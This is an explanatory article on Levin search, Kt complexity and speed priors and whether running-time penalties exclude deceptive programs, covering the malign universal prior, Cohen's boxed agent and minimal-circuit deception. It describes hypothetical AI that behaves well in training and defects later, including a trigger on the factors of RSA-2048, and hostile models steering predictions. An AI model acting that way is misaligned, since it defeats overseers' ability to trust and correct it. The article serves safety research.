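# Levin search, Kt complexity and the speed prior in arguments about deceptive AI

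## What do Levin search, Kt complexity and the speed prior measure?

Levin search, Kt complexity and the speed prior are related ideas from theoretical computer science that assess a program by both its length and its running time. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have asked whether a penalty on running time would exclude deceptive programs. The programs they have in mind are hostile programs that gain influence over an idealised predictor, and trained models that behave well only until deployment. Much of the answer depends on the size of the penalty, which the mathematics specifies exactly.

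### Program length and the universal prior

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, given the right program. A program p is a string of bits, |p| is its length, and its running time t is the number of elementary steps the machine takes to produce the output. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no much shorter program outputs it. Fortnow notes in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* that switching to a different universal machine changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on x. He also points out that the measure is odd in practice because it ignores time, so a tiny program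 counts as a good description even if it needs the life of the universe to finish.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a prior, meaning the probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. If the machine's program is generated by fair coin flips, the universal prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x. A program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves its weight. The programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so that their weights add up to at most one. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the reasoner takes every program that reproduces the data so far and averages their next bits by weight.

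The universal prior is called "universal" because of a theorem, which Schmidhuber (2003) states in *The New AI*: for every computable probability distribution, the prior assigns each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution assigns. Its predictions therefore converge to the right ones whenever the data come from a computable source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the claim of universality with a common Bayesian view that induction is justified only relative to assumptions and that no prior is universal. Another difficulty is that no algorithm can compute the universal prior, since no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

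In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define AIXI, an agent built on this prior. AIXI weights possible environments by the length of the programs that generate them, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It is uncomputable for the same reason as the prior.

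### Levin search

Leonid Levin's search algorithm applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number may be hard, but multiplication quickly tests any proposed answer. The algorithm can therefore run programs that nobody understands and reject any wrong answers they print.

In phase i, the search runs every program p of length at most i for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 3, for example, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. The search stops if a correct answer appears. Otherwise, phase i+1 restarts every program with twice as many steps and adds programs one bit longer. Each program's share of the time is therefore proportional to 2^(−|p|), its weight in the universal prior.

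A 10-bit program that solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including checking, gets only 2^9 = 512 steps in phase 19, so it first succeeds in phase 20, when it gets 1,024. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) calculates the total number of steps as if every bit string were a program. There are 2^l strings of length l, and each gets 2^(i−l) steps, so each length uses 2^i steps and phase i uses i·2^i. The first k phases therefore use 2^(k+1)·(k−1) + 2 steps. For k = 20, the total is about 39.8 million steps, compared with 1,000 for the program itself.

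Prefix-free programs reduce the number of steps because their shares add up to at most one. Phase i then takes at most 2^i steps, and all twenty phases together take fewer than 2^21, or about 2.1 million. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, presents Solomonoff's general version of this argument, in which the search takes roughly 2^(|p|+1) times as long as the solver p. That factor depends on the length of the solver but not on the size of the problem. If a 10-bit program could factor numbers, Levin search would take about 2,000 times as long as that program on both a ten-digit number and a thousand-digit one. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors like this, so by their usual standard the search is as good as the best possible method, even when nobody knows what that method is.

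The constant factor makes Levin search impractical. A 100-bit solver, which holds about as much information as thirteen typed characters, implies a slowdown of around 10^30. Fortnow concludes that in most cases the constant makes the result "no more than a theoretical oddity". Chedid points to a remedy that Solomonoff proposed in 1985, which is to build new solvers out of references to earlier solutions. This shortens the part still to be found, and each bit saved halves the search.

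Levin is less resigned about the constants. In his 2021 talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he observed that each extra bit a program needs because of the choice of universal machine doubles the search time, so it is crucial to choose a machine that wastes few bits. He suspects that human brains contain something like this, though he admits that this is just a feeling. He also said it was an open question whether some algorithm for a fully general search problem cannot be sped up even tenfold on any infinite set of cases.

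*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) is two pages long and mostly about another of Levin's discoveries, the class of problems that computer scientists now call NP-complete. Near the end, Levin states a theorem that any search problem of the kind he considers has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term polynomially related to the length of the input. He gives no proof, does not describe a search in phases, and does not define a complexity measure. Levin recalled that Andrei Kolmogorov found the notion of optimality too abstract and cared more about the NP-complete problems, but agreed to let him include the theorem.

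### Kt complexity

The measure came later. In 1984, Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, defined Kt in a short section on computing time; an earlier version of the paper had circulated as an MIT technical report in 1980. Fortnow credits the definition to the 1973 paper, whose text does not contain it, while *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) credits the paper of 1984. In today's notation,

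Kt(x) = min (|p| + log t),

where the minimum runs over all programs p that output x, t is the running time of p, and the logarithm has base 2.

Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the first phase of the search in which x appears, because a program p that outputs x in t steps finishes within its budget in phase i exactly when |p| + log t is at most i. For the 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, this sum is 10 + 9.97, so it first finishes in phase 20. Levin accordingly describes optimal search as going through candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt instead of increasing length. The two orders can differ a good deal, because a short mathematical proof, for example, may be much harder to find than a longer one.

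The sum also treats a doubling of running time as equal to one extra bit of length, so a program that is one bit shorter can run twice as long for the same total. (Levin measured both quantities in natural logarithms, which doesn't change this ratio.) The penalty on time is mild. Running for a million steps instead of one adds about 20 bits. Running for 2^100 steps, which would take some 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, adds 100 bits, as much as those thirteen typed characters. Much of the dispute over "malign" priors is about whether such a mild penalty could exclude programs that contain hostile agents.

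Unlike K, Kt is computable. Every string x has a program that contains x and prints it, so Kt(x) is at most some number B that is a little more than the length of x. If a program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most B, the program has at most B bits and finishes within 2^B steps. We can therefore find Kt(x) by running finitely many programs for finitely many steps and taking the lowest total among those that print x. This procedure fails for K because K puts no limit on running time. A short program that has run for a trillion steps without printing x might still print it later, and no computable rule can determine when to give up.

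Kt is computable, but the procedure just described takes exponential time, and it remains unclear how much of that time is necessary. According to *The program is still there* (2026), Brandt proved in 2024 that no linear-time algorithm can decide whether a string's Kt lies below a given threshold. The proof needs no unproven assumptions, but it leaves a large gap between linear and exponential time.

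### Two speed priors

Kt measures the complexity of a single string. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) wanted a computable probability distribution to replace the universal prior. He reasons that if a machine generates the data deterministically, it presumably has limited resources, so outputs that take very long to compute should be rare. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t.

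Schmidhuber's later account describes the coin-tossing procedure that produces his speed prior. The machine starts with an allowance of one step. When it has used up the allowance, it tosses a coin and either doubles the allowance on heads or ends the run on tails. When the program needs a new bit, the machine tosses again to get the bit and halves the allowance. The speed prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x.

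A program's length lowers its weight in two ways. The coin produces the right bits with probability 2^(−|p|). Those bits also cut the allowance by a factor of 2^|p|, so a program that needs t steps requires enough heads to raise the allowance to about 2^|p|·t, which happens with probability about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a weight of about 2^(−2|p|)/t. Filan and colleagues prove that the speed prior equals the sum of these weights up to a constant factor. They also propose a variant, S_Kt, that counts length once and gives each program the weight 2^(−|p|)/t, which is 2 to the power of minus its Kt cost.

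The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose two programs output the same string, one with 10 bits in 2^20 steps (about a million), the other with 20 bits in 32 steps. Under S_Kt they have weights of 2^(−30) and 2^(−25), so the fast program's weight is 32 times larger. Under Schmidhuber's prior they have weights of about 2^(−40) and 2^(−45), so the slow program's weight is larger by the same factor. Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalizes time less relative to length. A program that is one bit shorter can take four times as many steps and keep the same weight, compared with twice as many under S_Kt.

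As the data grow, a program's length stays fixed while its running time keeps increasing, so running time eventually matters more than length. Schmidhuber proved for his prior, and Filan and colleagues for S_Kt, that if some program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, then the combined share of the probability from all programs whose running times grow faster than f(n) shrinks to zero. This result holds in the limit, and getting close to it may take a lot of data. In the proof for S_Kt, the bound on the slow programs' share is 2^|p| multiplied by the ratio of fast to slow running time, where p is the fast program and |p| is its length in bits. If p is 1,000 bits long, the bound guarantees nothing until the slower programs take more than 2^1000 times as long.

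Filan and colleagues were the first to show how well either prior predicts in general and how long it takes to compute. In the table, "polynomial time" means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the sequence length n.

| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time | order of log n | order of log n |
| Extra loss on random data from a polynomial-time source | no useful bound; open in 2016 | order of √(n log n) |
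| Time to approximate it, for any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to approximate it along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

The logarithmic error bound follows from a single program. If a program p prints the first n bits in n² steps, S_Kt gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−|p|)/n². The total number of errors is at most twice the natural logarithm of the inverse of that probability, so it grows only with log n. For a 100-bit program and a million bits of data, the bound is less than 200 errors. Schmidhuber's prior doubles the contribution of |p|, but |p| is constant, so the bound still grows only with log n.

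The double counting does hurt prediction on random data. A program that outputs a particular run of n coin flips has to contain about n bits of noise. S_Kt counts those bits once, so it does almost as well as a predictor that knows the coin is fair, which also gives the run a probability of 2^(−n). Schmidhuber's prior counts them twice, so it falls further behind that predictor with every flip. The standard proof then gives only a trivial bound. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists, but they did not prove it.

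S_Kt predicts more kinds of data and takes more computation, again because of how it treats length. The algorithm for approximating either prior runs k phases of Levin search's program-running schedule and adds up the weights it finds. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the weight still missing after k phases is at most 2^(−k). Under S_Kt, many long, fast programs may still be missing, and the proof only bounds their total weight by about 2/k. S_Kt therefore needs exponentially more phases to guarantee a given accuracy.

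Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, even approximately. If a polynomial-time algorithm for S_Kt existed, we could use it to build a sequence in which every bit is the one the prior considers less likely. That sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, so by the error bound the prior could make only logarithmically many mistakes on it. But the prior is wrong about every bit by construction, which is a contradiction. A similar argument covers Schmidhuber's prior. More generally, a predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence cannot itself run in polynomial time.

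### Fixed time limits

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) set out to remove the exponential multiplier from Levin search's running time. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. It spends 10% of its time searching mathematical proofs for programs that provably do the same job within a provable time bound, 10% calculating those bounds for the given input, and 80% running whichever program has the lowest bound so far. The total time is at most five times the proven bound of any such program, plus a multiple of the time it takes to calculate the bound, plus a constant. If a much faster way to multiply matrices exists, together with a proof that it works, the algorithm will match it to within a factor of five on large enough matrices. An exponential term remains, however, because the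 added constant grows roughly as 2 to the power of the proof's length, and Hutter calls his estimates of the constants "tremendous".

AIXItl, his computable version of AIXI, instead limits programs to a maximum length l and a maximum time t per decision. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the construction. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before the agent starts, it searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. If a program has not answered within t steps, the agent stops it and sets its estimate to zero. Judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This comparison doesn't count a program that acts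 well but lacks provably valid reward estimates. Each decision takes on the order of 2^l·t steps, so the running time is again exponential in program length.

The same work by Hutter uses a limit of this kind in a version of the universal prior. Hypotheses that stay within the limits keep their usual weight of 2 to the power of minus their length, and all others have a weight of zero. Running time makes no difference within the limits, so a short program that uses every available step has the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once. Somebody also has to choose the limit beforehand. Filan and colleagues make this objection to a prediction method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, whose user must fix a polynomial time bound in advance and whose guarantee does not extend to sources that need more time. The speed prior S_Kt requires no such choice, because a program that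 takes twice as long keeps half its weight, however slow it already is.

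## Would charging for running time make the universal prior safe?

The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it simulates an entire universe before printing anything. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that this makes the prior "malign", meaning that programs containing agents with their own aims carry enough weight to steer important predictions. Penalizing running time seems like a natural remedy, but how well it works depends on how steep the penalty is and whether producing such agents requires simulating a whole universe.

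### How agents could steer the prior

Suppose someone feeds the prior a long recording from a camera and bases an important decision on its predictions. The program we would like the prior to favour simulates physics and reads off what the camera sees. That program isn't especially short, because it has to both state the laws of physics and pick out one camera on one planet. Christiano argues that a very different, shorter program could match the recording.

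This program specifies a simple universe, runs it, and reads its output from part of it, such as a single cell sampled at regular intervals. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can produce universes rich enough for life. If intelligent life evolves in one of them and spreads, its members may eventually work out the physics of their universe and notice that a universe this simple has a high weight in the universal prior. They can then simulate other civilizations, find out which of them rely on such a prior and what data they feed it, and write the matching sequence wherever a simple program would be likely to read it. The program then keeps predicting correctly, while competing programs are ruled out by their wrong predictions. When an important decision comes up, the universe's inhabitants write whatever leads to the outcome they want.

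Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that just predicts well. It would need extra bits only if it had to spell out the betrayal, and here the agents think of that themselves. The convergence theorem for the universal prior offers little protection, because it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Agents who predict honestly for years and lie once add very little to that total.

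The agents have a further advantage, which Christiano calls the "anthropic update". They gain nothing by predicting sequences that nobody uses, so they can concentrate on worlds where somebody makes an important decision using a version of the prior whose universal machine happens to favour the agents' universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On these guesses, concentrating this way multiplies the agents' weight on the relevant sequences by 10^9 to 10^12, which has the same effect as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

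Xu also estimates the length of the agents' program. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, which takes about 6 bytes to program in a favourable language. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for the rule that reads the output, for a total of 16 bytes. He suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain, because Xu bases it on small patterns that grow forever or copy themselves, and neither behaviour comes close to evolving minds. By contrast, he puts the data that would identify an important decision at a megabyte or more. The agents' program would be much shorter than that, but they gain influence only if it is also shorter than other programs that predict the same data equally well.

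### Could the agents control the output?

Michael Cohen, who has worked with Hutter on idealised agents, objected that the inhabitants of a program cannot know how the program produces output from their world. The output instructions are separate from the rules that run the universe, and nothing inside the universe changes when the program prints a symbol. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally probable one prints a 0. However intelligent the inhabitants are, they have no evidence to reason from. Cohen added that if they believe they exist only because their world's output has matched somebody's data so far, they should leave everything as it is, because one wrong bit might end their simulation.

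Christiano replied that the agents can guess, and can write in many places at once. A program that reads their message backwards fails early and loses its weight, so it does them no harm. The intended program is also hard to hit by chance, since very few reading rules pick out a particular camera. He supposed, for illustration, that a fraction 2^(−1000) of the rules read the camera while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The agents would then be 400 bits ahead. As for the fear of being switched off, he pointed out that nobody would run all these programs, and that a real predictor would reason about them in the abstract. He acknowledged that his argument therefore fails unless some of the agents care about how somebody reasons about them.

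Cohen also thought the agents would face tougher competition than Christiano allowed, because the anthropic update is a fairly simple idea and a short program could apply it directly, without evolving agents that might later deceive. He estimated that this program would take 30 bits. For agents who evolve, guess how to control the output and decide to deceive, his estimates added up to 96 bits, or 81 after he revised one of them. Christiano found it implausible that "a data stream worth manipulating" takes fewer bits to describe than some conspicuous pattern that a civilization could make on purpose. They did not settle the disagreement. All these figures are guesses, and the 66-bit gap between 30 and 96 corresponds to a factor of nearly 10^20 in weight, so the argument does not yet yield even a rough probability.

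*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises another doubt by pointing out that the agents would have to understand a predictor far more powerful than themselves, which considers their universe and countless others. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. The same condition applies to the argument about the speed prior. One reply was that such differences are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency, and the agents need only a more efficient method than the predictor's.

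That reply leaves a problem of self-reference. The agents can only approximate the universal prior, since no program computes it. Their approximation would contain agents with a cruder one, and so on. The errors might grow until they overwhelm the result. Defenders of the argument pointed to chess programs, which play well despite modelling their opponent's later moves very roughly. It is unclear whether the analogy holds, and people on both sides said it needed a formal model.

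### What a logarithmic charge buys

The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose Xu's 16-byte (128-bit) universe has to run for 10^120 steps, or about 2^400, before its agents produce useful output. A "direct predictor", a program without agents, matches the same data in 2^60 steps. If L is the direct predictor's length in bits, the penalties are as follows.

| Prior | Cost of the universe | Cost of the direct predictor | Direct predictor wins if L is below |
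|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 128 | L | 128 |
| S_Kt | 128 + 400 = 528 | L + 60 | 468 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2 × 128 + 400 = 656 | 2L + 60 | 298 |

Penalizing running time gives the direct predictor 340 extra bits under S_Kt, but only 170 under Schmidhuber's prior, where program length counts twice. Even the larger allowance is about 43 bytes. A 468-bit (58-byte) program is very unlikely to predict a camera feed full of human activity, so on these assumptions the universe with agents would still outweigh any realistic direct predictor.

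The comparison leaves out the bits that each program needs to pick out the right output. If the direct predictor has to locate the camera, Christiano's hypothetical 400-bit gap would more than cancel the 340 bits it gained. The anthropic update would help the agents by another 30 to 40 bits. However, the agents need extra time to simulate other civilizations, and Xu suggests that these delays might let other programs dominate. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so if the extra work squared the running time to 10^240 steps, it would add only another 400 bits to the agents' penalty.

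A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes a fixed time limit, with equal weights for all programs up to a maximum length and running time. It notes that the main guarantees of the universal prior have counterparts under this scheme. A limit of 2^60 steps would give this universe no weight at all, but it would not affect faster agents that fit within the limit.

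A penalty proportional to running time is harsher still. At one bit for every 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, simulating the universe adds around 10^108 bits, more than any saving in program length could offset. The direct predictor's penalty is 2^20 bits, or about a million. But a program that simply lists the recording needs roughly one bit for each bit of data, so it beats the direct predictor until the recording is more than a million bits long. Until then the prior favours a program that only copies past data, which doesn't help predict what comes next. Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, raised this problem with Cohen about an agent Cohen had designed. Cohen agreed that under a very steep penalty the agent's leading model would output random bits for a long time, but added that this would at least not be dangerous.

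### Cohen's boxed agent

Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types in rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximizes only the reward of the current episode. Its rewards are final before its actions can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing from power there. In some episodes, less and less often, a human mentor chooses the actions so that the agent can learn from them.

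But the agent has to believe this. In one model of the world, its reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is whatever the computer's memory ends up holding, which somebody outside could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data perfectly, and only the prior can favour the safe one.

Cohen's first version used a speed penalty that multiplied a model's weight by a number β, less than 1, for each step of computation allowed per episode. Christiano pointed out that the penalty applied to running the model but not to running the program that wrote the model. That program could work out the right predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and store them in a lookup table. This adds little more to its length than the bits needed to specify N. If an honest simulation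 takes 10^15 steps and β is below 0.999, the table avoids a penalty of about a trillion bits. Very large numbers can have very short descriptions, so the table would outweigh the honest simulation until N was larger than practically any number that a trillion-bit program can print. Cohen conceded the point and gave a one-in-five chance that programs with agents would dominate this version at some stage.

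In May 2019 he changed the prior to depend on the number of states in the model's Turing machine rather than on the length of its description. The version published in February 2020 replaced that prior with one that penalises memory use. A model's weight is now proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode. There is no limit on the number it can use between episodes. A model that tracks only the room during an episode should need fewer cells than one that also tracks the world outside, so the penalty favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

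Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting are among the agent's hypotheses, and that nobody tampers with the computer. Their "Space Requirements Assumption" is that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards uses more memory than the true model. From these assumptions they prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They also prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on models in which outside events cannot affect its current rewards approaches one as β approaches zero. To support the memory assumption, they report that among above-median programs on a leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is weak evidence about the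 particular models the assumption must exclude.

The proof does not establish how long the agent takes to become safe. Christiano noted that a hostile model loses weight whenever it makes the agent expect something that does not happen, so it can cause trouble only a finite number of times, but Dai worried that once might be enough. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, still offers only "informal claims" about the period before the guarantee takes effect.

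### Fast programs that reason

The universe in the worked example is slow to run because it has to evolve its agents from scratch. In the debate on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai suggested that a fast program might contain an agent from the start. An exact simulation of quantum physics seems to take exponential time on an ordinary computer, so if slow programs are penalized, the best predictor would be a clever approximation. Cohen answered that a program in which an agent uses an approximation must be slower than the approximation alone. Dai replied that the program with the agent may still be shorter, because specifying an agent with a reason to invent the approximation could take fewer bits than writing the approximation out.

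Christiano made the argument in terms of program length. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to state and a fast, accurate approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program that contains the approximation needs all N bits, while a program that does science needs little more than n because it can derive the approximation itself. If n were 1,000 and N were 10,000, the scientific program would be about 9,000 bits shorter, and under S_Kt it could take nearly 2^9000 times as long and still have the same weight. The worry is that a program capable of this research may also be an agent with its own goals.

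Cohen thought that "do science" must be shorter than "do science and then betray the user", so the prior should favor the harmless program. Xu later answered this objection for simulated civilizations, but the answer carries over only if the simplest program that does good science also has long-term goals. Neither side showed whether it does. Cohen was also 97% confident that running a prediction method inside an agent would at least double the method's running time. How much that matters depends on the penalty for running time. Doubling the time adds a single bit under S_Kt, but if the penalty is one bit for every 2^40 steps, doubling 2^60 steps adds about a million bits. Christiano thought that a sufficiently steep penalty might work, for example one based on the size of a circuit, but regarded this as an open question.

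Jessica Taylor doubts that a program would have to simulate the agents. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, she imagines aliens who build "zoos", real planets much like Earth, and influence what people on them say. A predictor that knows only its own data might conclude that it is probably in a zoo. A program could reach this conclusion by reasoning about how common zoos are, and Taylor argues that such reasoning can be both short and fast, so she does not expect the speed prior to help. Someone who replied to her asked how the program could know what the aliens would write without simulating them, and why a planet under alien control should have a higher weight than one nobody controls, unless the weights of a great many zoos are added together. The first question matters most for a speed prior, because a program that has to work out a specific message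 may lose the time it saved by reasoning abstractly.

### Hypotheses about what the predictor sees

Vanessa Kosoy partly answers that question in her review of Xu's essay. A powerful reasoner cannot simulate other universes in detail, but it may be able to estimate which kinds of civilization are common among simple universes and what they tend to want. She calls this study "metacosmology". If the reasoner concludes that it is probably inside a simulation, it may start acting on what it thinks the simulators want, without anyone having to compute their universe step by step.

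Kosoy traces the problem to "cartesian" hypotheses, which are framed around the agent's own observations. A cartesian hypothesis has to describe a world and also explain why the agent sees that world from one particular place. For an ordinary physical world, this explanation adds a lot of complexity. Simulators can make it much simpler by placing the agent's point of view in the simplest part of their universe that they control. A speed prior doesn't remove this advantage, so Kosoy expects the problem to affect any sufficiently capable agent that favours simple explanations and frames its hypotheses this way. When a commenter suggested that an AI could stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflicted, she replied that it would stop constantly unless it ignored small conflicts. If it ignored them, the hostile hypotheses would win anyway, because the agent would consider them overwhelmingly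 more likely. She presents this argument informally and leaves the formal analysis for later.

Others have moved towards parts of this view. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Christiano's reasoning depends little on the universal prior and can be replaced by a more general argument. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, became more sympathetic because the universal prior does not account for the fact that any real predictor is "running on a computer" and is part of the world it predicts. He thinks this mistake might give hostile agents an opportunity, but still has many reservations about whether they could use it. If this mistake is the source of the problem, penalizing running time lowers the prior weight of some hostile programs but does not correct the mistake.

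## Can the smallest circuit that solves a task be deceptive?

Under S_Kt, doubling a program's running time adds a penalty of one bit. Counting the gates in a Boolean circuit penalises extra computation much more heavily. Each gate computes something simple, such as the AND of two bits, and the circuit has no loops, so every step needs its own gate and twice as much work takes about twice as many gates. In May 2018 Christiano asked, in *Open question*, whether a minimal circuit, the one with the fewest gates that solves a task to a required standard, could be a "daemon". By this he meant a learned optimiser, an agent inside the circuit that solves the task only because doing so serves its own goals, and that may behave differently when it no longer serves them. He suspected that the answer was no. His example of a task was predicting his own behaviour.

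### Why the answer might be no

Christiano's first intuition is that such an agent does unnecessary reasoning. If it works out whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". The smaller circuit would also be unable to decide to predict badly. His second intuition is that the agent has to compute the prediction somehow, so the gates that do this form a smaller circuit inside the larger one. If 900 million gates out of a billion compute the prediction and the rest serve the agent's own plans, the 900 million would solve the task by themselves, so the billion-gate circuit is not minimal.

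These intuitions are hard to turn into a proof, partly because nobody has an exact definition of such an agent. Some tasks also inherently involve agents. Even the smallest circuit that predicts what a scheming person will do must compute something like that person's scheming. In the discussion that followed, people called agents like this "downstream", because they are there only for the circuit to predict, and contrasted them with "upstream" agents, whose own planning produces the right answers. Christiano's intuitions are about upstream agents, and he expected a proof to need some assumption that excludes tasks with agents built in.

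One commenter proposed a counterexample in which the task is to predict what Christiano would say after n rounds of thought, for any n up to some limit. A circuit that always simulates the maximum number of rounds needs no gates for stopping early. It predicts correctly as long as the simulated Christiano ignores the extra rounds on training inputs, but on other inputs he could use them to scheme. Another commenter replied that if he ignores the extra rounds in training, a circuit that simulates a single round gives the same answers with fewer gates.

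Cryptographic obfuscation rules out the obvious way to prove Christiano's conjecture, which is to give an efficient procedure that turns any circuit containing such an agent into a smaller one that still solves the task. Obfuscation scrambles a circuit so that its outputs stay the same but no efficient method can separate its parts, including the gates that serve the agent. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because scrambling adds gates and so the scrambled circuit is not minimal. Christiano still believed the conjecture for this reason, but he regarded obfuscation as just one example of how tangled a computation can be, so a proof could not treat it as a special case. The proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

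Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. Neural networks, for example, often use the same weights in many places. He thought it was worth studying because it resembles more important problems and people have unusually strong intuitions about it. He would have been even more interested in a proof that minimal circuits can be deceptive than in a proof that they cannot.

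### The cost of checking for training

Evan Hubinger, who worked on Christiano's question at OpenAI with his guidance, describes the hope that strong selection for speed should favour honest programs over deceptive ones in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A deceptive program that behaves well only until deployment has to do the task and also check whether it is still in training, which takes time that an honest program doesn't spend.

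In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger adds that a deceptive model must also work out that pursuing the training objective serves its own goals. But he points out that a model with memory can store this conclusion and then needs only enough computation to look it up.

The check itself can also be small. In the discussion of his 2019 argument, Hubinger imagined a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Recognising the factors is much easier than finding them, because the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result. With schoolbook multiplication, this takes roughly six million gates, or 0.6% of a billion-gate circuit. If only the smallest circuit can be selected, even one unnecessary gate rules a circuit out. But there is strong evidence that finding the smallest circuit is intractable,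 so any practical method would have to accept one that is merely small. A method that came within 1% of the minimum could still select a circuit with this check.

### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger argues that even a perfect search for the smallest circuit might not be safe, because the circuit it finds may itself be a learner. For many tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples", the smallest circuit may be one that searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the examples, and then runs it. Hubinger models each task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving between states, and a reward for each step.

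1. Assume that there is a set of tasks for which the minimal circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it. "Minimal" means that no smaller circuit reaches the required average reward across the set.
2. Assume also that for one task in the set, this search yields a deceptive policy.
3. Join the tasks into one large task. Its states are all the states of the original tasks, and each run starts in one of them and never crosses into another. The actions and rewards stay the same.
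4. The expected reward on the joint task equals the average reward across the original set. A circuit therefore meets the standard for one exactly when it meets the standard for the other, so the same circuit is minimal for both.
5. When a run of the joint task starts in the troublesome part, this circuit finds the deceptive policy and runs it. The joint task therefore has a minimal circuit that behaves deceptively.

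The argument's last three steps are straightforward, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. Hubinger gives plausible reasons for them but does not prove them.

A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". If we replace the word with "bad at chess", every step still works. The proof also doesn't need the circuit to perform a search. It shows only that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then some single task has a minimal circuit with that property. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member, so the two problems are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but replied that the search matters because it gives a reason to believe the proof's assumptions hold for deception. He said he would be much less confident of them for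 other properties.

He makes the second assumption because the fastest search does not find the fastest policy. Suppose a circuit tests 50,000 candidate policies at 20,000 gates each, or a billion gates in total, and then uses another 20,000 to run the winner. A winner that was 10% smaller would save 2,000 gates, but testing even one more candidate to find it would add 20,000. Minimizing the total number of gates therefore shapes the search but hardly affects the policy it finds.

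Hubinger expects such a search to settle on whatever policies are easiest to reach, which are likely to be simple. He considers simple policies dangerous for much the same reason that Christiano considers the universal prior malign: there are many short, powerful optimisers with simple goals, most of those goals are not the ones we want, and many of the optimisers would do well in training because being selected benefits them. Hubinger cautions that this reasoning does not carry over directly to real machine learning. The second assumption is therefore only as strong as the argument that simple policies are dangerous. He also grants that the circuit as a whole really does search for a policy that solves the task, but the danger comes from the policy it finds.

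### Would the smallest circuit learn?

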